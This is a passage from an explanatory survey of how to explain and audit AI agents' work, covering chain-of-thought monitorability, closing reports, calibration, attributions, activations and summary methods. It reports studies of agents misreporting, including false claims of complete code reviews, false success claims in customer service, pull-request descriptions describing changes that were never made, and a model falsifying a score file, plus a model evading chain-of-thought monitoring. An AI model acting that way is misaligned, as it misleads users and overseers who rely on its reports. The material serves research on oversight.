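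*Monitorability* is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

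Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque.

Amii's conclusion that nobody should rely on the chain of thought, even for debugging, goes too far, because the models in Young's experiment acknowledged most of the hints that swayed them. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly mirror the computation. But a factor's appearance in the reasoning is stronger evidence than its absence. The aquarium agent's line about ages is fair evidence that age affected its choice of ticket, but the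 lack of a line about residency isn't evidence that residency had no effect.

### The agent's closing report

The agent usually ends a run with a message stating what it has done. This is the signal users are most likely to read, and often the only one they read.

Smyth and colleagues tested these reports with twelve models and five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service. The files were few enough for each model to process at once, and the prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file untouched. Its report claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. So 80.4 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

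Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more (76.8 percent), but their users knew the review was unfinished.

Having the agent delegate work to other agents led to more complete reviews but not to more honest reports. When a delegated review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the document on testing and safety that accompanies the model), in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6.

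Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, after simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so the 80 percent figure does not describe ordinary work. *AutoformBench* (2026) found very few false reports in mathematics. Its agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and 2,959 of their 2,969 recorded final reports agreed with an independent grader. The other ten falsely claimed success. The results differ partly because the 80 percent figure covers only reports on incomplete work, while the *AutoformBench* figure covers all reports. Another reason is probably that an agent can run a proof through the checker before it reports, but nothing alerts it to a file that it skipped.

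Results from customer service are similar. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents changed flights, returned goods or fixed phone problems. The database showed whether the agent had done the job. Agents claimed success in 45 and 47 percent of their failures in the airline and retail tasks, respectively. They did so in only 3 percent of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

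A user who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such messages are false. Advani counted 616 false claims of success and 8,146 real successes. If every real success also produced such a message, about 7 percent of the messages would be false. That error rate is more serious for a $686 refund than for a lunch order.

Having another language model check the conversation didn't solve the problem. None of the five judge models Advani tried scored above 0.65 AUROC on these conversations, even when given the full task specification, because they took confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83.

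When a coding agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, the description serves as its closing report. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged 1.7 percent as having descriptions clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. Among the descriptions they classified by hand as partly or wholly inconsistent, the most common fault (45.4 percent) was claiming a change that the agent had not made. The 1.7 percent figure is a rough estimate, because their detector found only 54.8 percent of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

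Other comparisons are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their edits, with similarity scores slightly above those of human programmers (0.936 for agents and 0.929 for humans on one measure). Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found agents slightly worse than people at summarizing a whole pull request (0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people). These scores measure how closely two texts resemble each other, so a description can score well even if part of it is false. For example, "fixed the login error and added a test" closely resembles code that fixes the login error but adds no test.

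### Confidence, probability and agreement

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict to a significant degree whether they will answer a question correctly. But the figure is itself generated text, so it needs checking against results.

A developer with access to the model's calculations can also read off *token probabilities*. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for each possible next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product

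*P*(answer) = *P*(*t₁*) × *P*(*t₂* | *t₁*) × … × *P*(*tₙ* | *t₁*, …, *tₙ₋₁*),

where every term also depends on the prompt. This is the probability that the model writes these exact words, not that they are true. If it is equally likely to write "750 dollars" or "$750", neither version can have a probability above one half, though the answer is the same. In the aquarium case, the figure would be misleadingly high. Once the form displayed a total of 750, the agent only had to copy it, so the probability of "750" would be close to 1. The doubtful step was line 8.

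Repeating the run can expose that step. If the agent chooses the resident ticket in seven of ten runs and the non-resident ticket in three, the choice apparently depends on something the request left open. If it chooses the resident ticket all ten times, the teacher still owes the surcharge, because agreement between runs measures only how stable the choice is, and a stable choice can be wrong. Each repeated run also adds to the cost and has to stop before any purchase.

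A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. To measure this, researchers group answers by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 45 (75 percent) are right, and 40 answers at 60 percent confidence, of which 24 (60 percent) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

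A useful score needs low calibration error, but it also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. This system is right 69 percent of the time overall, so if it attached "69 percent" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which answers to check. Calibration on quiz questions also doesn't guarantee calibration on bookings. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, lists communicating uncertainty among the major gaps in research on explaining agents.

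### Feature attributions

SHAP, the attribution method from the medication example, is based on the *Shapley value* from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

A made-up model gives a risk of 0.30 when given neither the patient's age nor kidney function, 0.40 with age alone, 0.50 with kidney function alone, and 0.90 with both. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. Kidney function adds 0.20 or 0.50, so its score is 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.90.

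The scores don't show how the inputs combined. Half of the rise occurs only when both inputs are present, but a clinician can't tell that from "age +0.25". The scores also depend on what the method substitutes for a missing value, such as the average patient's value. Attribution suits models with a modest number of fixed inputs. To apply it to a long agent run, someone would first have to decide what counts as an input. Removing an input, such as a sentence from a web page, can also leave text unlike anything the model would normally receive.

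### Internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes many numbers called *activations*, which interpretability researchers try to read directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activation patterns that the model can put into words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a tool that uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. For every word in the vocabulary, the tool finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. When applied to a run of the model, it returns a list of words for each layer. In one example, the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers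 "8", and "spider" appears in the list at an intermediate layer, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A word on the list could be a by-product of a calculation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal patterns. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a sentence in the chain of thought, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the answer change.

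The method can also reveal things the written text omits. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file instead of improving the system it was working on, "manipulation" appeared on the list as the model typed the false values. But a single word leaves much to interpretation, and Anthropic says only that another word on the list, "realistic", likely reflected an intention to make the data look plausible.

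These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of its processing bypasses them. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language of a Spanish passage as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An empty list therefore doesn't prove that a factor had no influence. Anthropic, which studied its own models, calls the tool imperfect. The tool also requires access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

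### What each signal can support

The ranking below is a judgement based on evidence from different tasks and models. Records and experiments rank above the model's own descriptions of its work, assuming that the agent could not alter the log. Each signal is ranked on its own, but a closing report that somebody has checked against the log is as good evidence as the log.

| Rank | Signal | A statement it can support | What it leaves open |
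|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions and tool results | "The agent chose the resident ticket." | Why it did so |
| 2 | Retrieved sources | "The page the agent opened lists two child prices." | Whether the agent used the page, and whether the page is right |
| 3 | Agreement between runs | "In three of ten runs, the agent chose the other ticket." | Which ticket is right |
| 4 | Internal activations, tested by intervention | "Replacing this concept changed the answer." | What else influenced the answer |
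| 5 | Feature attributions | "Kidney function raised this risk score more than age did." | How the inputs combined, and whether the model should rely on them |
| 6 | Chain of thought | "The agent's reasoning mentioned the children's ages." | Whether something it didn't mention mattered more |
| 7 | Stated confidence and token probabilities | "On similar tasks, answers with this score were right 75 percent of the time." | Whether this answer is right |
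| 8 | Closing report | "The agent reports that it has read every file." | Whether it has |

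## Which moments of an agent's work are worth showing?

The aquarium log is equally strong evidence that the agent closed a cookie banner (line 3) and that it chose the resident ticket (line 8), but only the ticket choice matters to the teacher. Researchers already had to select which moments to show before language-model agents existed, when they wanted to show people how an agent plays a game or drives a simulated car. A full recording can run for hours, most of it uneventful, and viewers may give up before anything interesting happens. One solution is to show the moments when a different action would have changed the outcome most.

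### Highlights from a game of Pac-Man

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, turned this idea into an algorithm for agents that learn by reinforcement learning. Such an agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the food. The *action value* *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

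*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), over all actions *a*

In the experiments, the algorithm picked five clips from 50 simulated games, as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and keep a running record of its last 40 states and actions.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add one for this state. If it is full, add one only if this state is more important than the least important state in the summary, and drop that state's clip.
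4. Let the game run for ten more states, then save the last 40 as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the moment and what followed.
5. After adding a clip, wait 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

The table gives made-up values for four states in which Pac-Man stands at a crossroads. A power pellet lets him eat the ghosts for a short time.

| State | Situation | Values of the four moves | Highest − lowest | Highest − average |
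|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | No ghost nearby | 310, 305, 305, 300 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | A ghost on one side | 420, 420, 420, 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 3 | A power pellet on one side | 600, 360, 360, 360 | 240 | 180 |
| 4 | Ghosts on three sides | 400, 20, 20, 20 | 380 | 285 |

Suppose the summary has room for only two clips and the agent meets the states in this order, far enough apart. States 1 and 2 go in because there is room. State 3 then replaces state 1, and state 4 replaces state 3. The viewer sees two escapes from ghosts but not what the agent does with a power pellet.

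A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state only with the most similar state in the summary. State 3 is most like state 1, since neither has a ghost nearby, and replaces it. State 4 is most like state 2 but slightly less important, so it stays out. The viewer now sees one escape and one power pellet. The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are, which is easy to define for Pac-Man but may be harder for other tasks.

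Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people it was significant for all three. For the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse version as with the original.

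*From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a baseline when testing written summaries of agents. But Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that separate summaries have limits when users are choosing between two agents, so they summarize the agents' disagreements instead.

Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the importance formula. It relies on the agent's own value estimates, so if the agent is badly trained, the formula may miss moments that people would consider important. It also depends on the worst available action, even if no agent would take it. A car can nearly always steer into a barrier, which would make almost every moment of a drive look important.

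### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. A state is *critical* if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the researchers set. The last column of the table shows the difference this makes. State 2 drops from first place to third because three of its four moves are safe, and state 4 rises to first because a random move there would probably be fatal.

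If the action values aren't available, researchers can use the policy's *entropy*, which is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action and high when it spreads its choices evenly. Low entropy marks a critical state. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Otherwise, the agent may settle on one action in each state, and every state will look critical.

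The researchers trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. The policies crashed about equally often, but the worse one failed in some simple situations that the better one handled. The researchers took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded states, sorted these into ten groups of similar states to avoid near-duplicates, and showed the most critical state from each group. Sixty participants saw either these states, random states or a one-minute recording, and then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also tended to trust the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant.

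In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, 72 people saw either a performance figure or a small set of critical states, most of which contained a planted error. Trust fell sharply when the agent made the wrong move in a critical state, but not significantly when a state that should have been in the set was missing. Viewers can notice a missing state only if they know the task well enough to expect it. The teacher had the same problem with a log that contained nothing about residency.

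### Choosing examples for a particular viewer

A summary is useful only if viewers can extend it to situations that it doesn't contain. *Machine teaching* selects examples by modelling how the learner will do that. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assumed that people who watch a self-driving car work out what it is trying to achieve. They described the car's goals by a set of weights, *θ*, on features such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerates. A viewer who has seen the examples *ξ₁* to *ξₙ* then believes in each possible set of weights with probability

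*P*(*θ* | *ξ₁*, …, *ξₙ*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) × *P*(*ξ₁* | *θ*) × … × *P*(*ξₙ* | *θ*).

The algorithm adds whichever traffic situation most increases the probability of the true weights. An empty road is a poor example because aggressive and cautious cars behave alike on it. A car that speeds up to cut in front of another reveals much more about its weights.

For a viewer who reasons perfectly, the algorithm needed only one example, because that example ruled out every other set of weights. Real people can't make such fine distinctions. In the most successful model, viewers rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a noticeably different path. People who saw examples chosen with this model were better at recognizing the car's driving style in new situations than people who saw the single example (p = 0.025), so the approach depends on having a good model of the viewer. But they were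 not significantly better than people who saw random situations (p = 0.23), so even the best of these models was not clearly worth using by itself.

People may also ignore goals and expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, simulated both kinds of viewer for an agent that moves around a grid of coloured tiles. With a summary designed for viewers who infer goals, the goal-inferring viewer correctly predicted all nine test moves and the similarity-based viewer predicted one. With a summary designed for viewers who rely on similarity, the goal-inferring viewer predicted two and the similarity-based viewer predicted seven.

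The researchers then showed the summaries to 147 people. In a medical task, where the agent chose drugs on the basis of blood tests, 78 percent of participants described matching similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. They predicted 45 percent of the agent's choices with the similarity summary and 33 percent with the goal summary; random guessing would give 25 percent. On the coloured grid, participants did about equally well with either summary (38 and 37 percent), and their reasoning varied. Those who described inferring a goal got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for those who described using similarity, although these groups had only 20 and 11 members. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on similarity when the subject is unfamiliar.

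Suppose the booking agent always takes the cheapest ticket. A teacher who infers the agent's goals might guess this from the aquarium booking alone. A teacher who expects the agent to do what it did in similar cases might conclude only that it takes resident tickets, and would also need to see a booking where another option, such as a family pass, was cheapest.

### Rerunning a language model from one step

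Language-model agents don't normally come with action values. A developer can instead go back to one step, let the model continue from there many times and see how much the outcome changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for sentences in a chain of thought. They generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original and compared the final answers:

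importance = *D*(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it), where *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent without it, and its wrong answer is always the same, the importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 using natural logarithms. The importance is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

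One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach the correct answer. An older method, which involves stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer, did not detect the sentence's effect because the model had not yet done the conversion.

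Across 20 chains of thought, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, which often only carried out the plan. The same is true in the aquarium log, where the total first appears in line 10 but line 8 has already settled the price of the children's tickets. Highlighting line 10 would therefore draw attention to the wrong step.

The main results come from one fairly small model and ten maths problems, although Bogdan and colleagues also tried their techniques on other reasoning models. The method also takes a lot of computation. Chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would mean 14,400 per chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that models often write a removed idea again later, which makes it look less important than it was. Its stricter measure therefore estimates what happens when the idea is absent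 from the entire chain of thought.

If the agent makes the same choice in every run, as it might with the resident ticket, reruns also can't measure that choice's effect unless somebody deliberately changes the setting.

### Finding the choices that matter in the aquarium run

Here, a simple counterpart to the action-value formula is the highest total minus the lowest across the available options for one choice, with everything else unchanged. This doesn't require running the agent again, because line 4 of the log lists the prices.

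| Choice | Possible totals in dollars | Spread | Did the teacher's request settle it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Child or adult tickets for the pupils | 750 or 1,400 | 650 | Yes |
| Resident or non-resident child tickets | 750 or 1,050 | 300 | No |
| Weekday or weekend | 750 or 806 | 56 | No |
| Order in which the agent opens the web pages | 750 | 0 | No |

Ranking choices by spread alone would put the wrong one first. Charging the pupils as adults would cost an extra 650 dollars, but the teacher had given their ages, and the agent used them correctly. She needs to see the choices that have a large spread and that she never specified. Residency ranks first among these, followed by the day of the visit. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that an interface called Sidecar, which points out such decisions while an agent works, helped people notice gaps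 in their instructions. It also matters whether a choice would surprise the user.

Unlike *Q*(*s*, *a*), the spread in dollars doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Even if the agent considered the cheaper ticket obviously right, the spread would still be $300. But the method can only compare options that somebody has found, and trying them one at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. In this example the effects add up, but if the aquarium gave residents a discount only on weekdays, a developer would have to test the two choices together.

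The spread also doesn't show when a choice becomes final. Pressing the payment button leaves the total at 750 dollars, so it would score zero, even though the ticket can't be corrected afterward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends explicit confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending emails or modifying files, along with a way to reverse them. The spread gives a designer a reason to mention residency, and the mention should come before the payment because the payment is hard to undo.

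### When important moments give a false picture of routine ones

Important moments are by definition unusual. If each of the 50 Pac-Man games lasted 1,000 states, the five clips would contain 200 of 50,000 states, or 0.4 percent. A viewer could conclude that the agent spends its time dodging ghosts. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that the moments HIGHLIGHTS selects are representative of an agent's best performance, and argues that importance shouldn't be the only criterion.

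In the driving experiment on machine teaching, people readily generalized from one-sided examples. Those who had seen the car use only one of two possible manoeuvres, such as merging in front of another car but never behind it, tended to assume that it always did so. They did worse on tests of the missing manoeuvre than people who had seen neither. When the researchers chose examples that covered every kind of manoeuvre, people did better than with random examples (p = 0.049), but this is weak evidence because the researchers made many comparisons.

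Showing people an agent's critical states may also make them trust it too much. Participants who saw critical states were less willing to take over in critical situations than those who saw random states or a recording. This was true for both driving policies, including the one that failed in simple traffic, although participants still distinguished between the two.

Showing people an ordinary stretch of the agent's work can also mislead them. In the Pac-Man study, clips from the start of play were especially misleading when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took early risks that looked reckless. Viewers were also poor judges of whether they had seen enough. When choosing between the two stronger agents, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary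 don't know what it leaves out.

How serious this is depends on what the user has to decide. The teacher is approving one booking, so she needs to see the choice that could cost her 300 dollars, however unusual it is. If the school is deciding whether to let the agent book all its trips, seeing only the agent's most consequential choices could make the agent look far more dangerous, or more skilful, than it usually is. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is so they don't give it too much or too little weight, but they didn't test this. For the school, that could mean adding "this happened in 3 of 200 bookings" to an example of a wrong ticket, and including a few random bookings.

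## How is an explanation fitted to what the user already expects?

Ranking an agent's choices by how much they change the outcome gives every user the same list. But a teacher who takes a class to the aquarium every year already knows that residents pay less, while one who has just moved to the area may not. A user's expectations also affect what she wants explained. "Why did you book 10:30?" can mean "Why not 9:30?" or "Why didn't you ask me first?", and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other.

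### Why this rather than that?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He argued that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to the publications he surveyed, people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. People who give an explanation adapt it to what they think the listener already believes. People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. For example, a teacher who hears that most large groups get the 10:30 entry will still want to know why.

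Miller adopts two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The *fact* is what happened, and the *foil* is what the person expected instead. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. A *contrastive* explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?"

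Under Lipton's *Difference Condition*, an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Eight legs explain why it labelled one picture "spider" rather than "beetle". The number of legs can't explain why it labelled another picture "fly" rather than "beetle", since both have six, so the explanation should cite the number of eyes, which is five for the fly and two for the beetle in Miller's simplified table.

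A contrastive answer can also be easier to find than a full one. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats Lipton's point that the explainer only has to know how the two cases differ, not everything that caused the event. This helps in explaining language models, because nobody can list all the causes of an output.

Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity how something came about and want an unbroken chain of causes. For example, a pupil who wonders how an agent manages to buy a ticket has no other outcome in mind. The contrastive account fits best when something has surprised the user.

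Several causes may still separate the fact from the foil, and people then tend to pick the abnormal one. The 1986 Challenger explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour deliberate actions. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants rated an explanation of an accident on an icy road higher if someone had sprayed the road with water on purpose than if the water came from a storm.

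The explanations people find satisfying are not always true. Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient's symptoms that either one disease or a combination of diseases could explain. Some still chose the single disease after she told them how common each disease was, even though the combination was more likely. A designer who follows people's preferences too closely can therefore produce explanations that users like but that are wrong.

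The psychologist Denis Hilton treats explaining as a kind of conversation, subject to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speakers. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. An explainer should therefore skip causes the listener already knows. Software can do this only if it has some representation of what the listener knows.

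### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti and colleagues turned this idea into a search problem in 2017. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes their method, *model reconciliation*, in detail. The method applies to agents that plan with an explicit model of their task, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it). The agent looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

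To explain its plan, the agent uses its own model of the task and an estimate of the user's model, meaning what she believes about the agent and its task. When the two models differ, a plan that is best in the agent's model can look wasteful or impossible to the user. The agent then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make its plan look best to her.

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a rescue robot inside a damaged building. Its commander, outside with an old map, expects it to take the shortest route, but debris now blocks that route. The robot can clear the debris and do what the commander expects, which may be slow, or take another route and tell the commander about the blockage.

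Let *U* be the estimate of the user's model, and let *U* + *E* be that model after the user has accepted a set of corrections *E*. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and *C_min*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation complete if

*C*(*π*, *U* + *E*) = *C_min*(*U* + *E*).

An explanation *E* is complete in this sense if it leaves the user unable to think of a better plan, even if it doesn't cover everything that influenced the behaviour. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest such *E*.

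The user may later learn something else that makes the plan look bad again. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest *E* that rules this out. It must satisfy

*C*(*π*, *U* + *E* + *F*) = *C_min*(*U* + *E* + *F*)

for every set *F* of the remaining differences between the two models, including the empty set.

### Why 10:30 and not 9:30?

Suppose the teacher expects her group of 56 to enter the aquarium at 9:30, which is worth 20 dollars more to her than entering at 10:30. The agent books 10:30. She doesn't know three facts:

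- (a) The 9:30 entry is full for groups of more than 40.
- (b) Groups may split.
- (c) A split group pays 80 dollars for a second guide.

The table treats the later start as a cost of 20 dollars and leaves out the tickets, which cost the same in every case.

| Facts the teacher knows | 9:30 together | 9:30 in two groups | 10:30 together | Does 10:30 look best to her? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0 | Not an option | 20 | No |
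| a | Full | Not an option | 20 | Yes |
| a and b | Full | 0 | 20 | No |
| a and c | Full | Not an option | 20 | Yes |
| a, b and c | Full | 80 | 20 | Yes |

The other three combinations leave out fact a, so the teacher would still believe that everyone could enter together at 9:30 at no extra cost. Fact a is therefore the minimally complete explanation. But if another teacher then tells her that groups may split, she will think that two groups could enter at 9:30 for free, and the agent's booking will look like a mistake. Facts a and c together still explain the booking once she knows this, so they are the minimally monotonic explanation.

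The mathematics treats b and c as separate corrections, but in ordinary English it is hard to mention the fee without revealing that groups may split. For example, "The 9:30 entry is full for groups over 40, and splitting yours would cost 80 dollars for a second guide" reveals all three facts. This does no harm here, because a teacher who knows all three would still think 10:30 is best.

To find the minimally complete explanation, the agent starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, working out the best plan each time. To find the monotonic explanation, it starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. Here it can leave out b. Leaving out c would make splitting look free, and leaving out a would make the original 9:30 plan look possible.

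Three differences give eight combinations, but 20 would give more than a million, and the agent may have to solve a new planning problem for each combination. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest replacing the search for the best plan with quicker checks, such as whether the agent's plan works and whether the plan the user expected fails. With these checks, the agent may stop searching before its plan looks best to the user.

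The monotonic explanation can leave out a fact that the shortest explanation includes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers its body into a crouch. Someone who thinks Fetch can just drive off will wonder why it tucks in its arm, and the shortest answer is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if that person later learns that driving also requires a crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. The monotonic explanation is that driving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one.

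Sreedharan and colleagues report a study in which people judged a simulated robot's routes through a building and could ask for details missing from their map. Most participants correctly identified whether a route was possible and whether it was the best one. In another study, participants explained routes themselves. When asked to give as little information as possible, they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The definition therefore describes something people do naturally, at least with maps. The method assumes that users can work out the best plan once they have all the facts, but in bigger problems many won't be able to.

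A shorter explanation also gives the user less chance to correct the agent. Suppose the agent is wrong about the 20 dollars, because the bus arrives at 9:15 and the teacher would pay 100 dollars to avoid an hour's wait with 50 children. Splitting the group for 80 dollars is then her best option. If she hears only that 9:30 is full, she will accept 10:30 and end up 20 dollars worse off without knowing it, whereas hearing about the second guide would let her ask for the split. If she still has to approve the booking, the explanation should therefore mention the second guide, even if nobody else is likely to tell her about it.

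### Bayesian teaching

Model reconciliation gives the user facts. An explainer can also show examples and let the user draw her own conclusion. In *Bayesian teaching*, the explainer chooses an example in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the truth. If *h* is the true rule, *x* is a possible example and the explainer has no other reason to favour any of the examples, then

*P*(show *x*) = *P*(*h* | *x*) / Σ *P*(*h* | *x*′),

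where the sum runs over all the available examples *x*′. *P*(*h* | *x*) is the learner's belief in the true rule after she has seen the example. As in machine teaching, it depends partly on what she believed beforehand, so the best example differs from learner to learner.

Suppose the booking agent always takes the cheapest ticket. One teacher thinks it equally likely that the agent always takes the cheapest ticket, the first one on the form, or the resident ticket. Another has already seen the agent buy a non-resident ticket, so she rules out the resident ticket and thinks the other two are equally likely. The agent has three past bookings to choose from.

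| Past booking | First teacher's belief in "cheapest" afterwards | Chance of showing it to her | Second teacher's belief in "cheapest" afterwards | Chance of showing it to her |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aquarium: takes the resident ticket, which is cheapest and first on the form | 0.33 | 18% | 0.50 | 20% |
| Museum: takes the resident ticket, which is cheapest but second on the form | 0.50 | 27% | 1.00 | 40% |
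| Zoo: takes a family pass, which is cheapest but last on the form | 1.00 | 55% | 1.00 | 40% |

The zoo booking is the best example for the teacher with three theories because it rules out both of the wrong ones. For the teacher who has already dropped the resident theory, the museum booking works just as well. A product could show the highest-ranked booking, as the machine-teaching algorithm for self-driving cars did with traffic situations. The calculation assumes that the teacher notices everything relevant. If she doesn't spot that the family pass was the cheapest option at the zoo, she will learn much less from the example than the table indicates.

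### Belief-desire-intention agents

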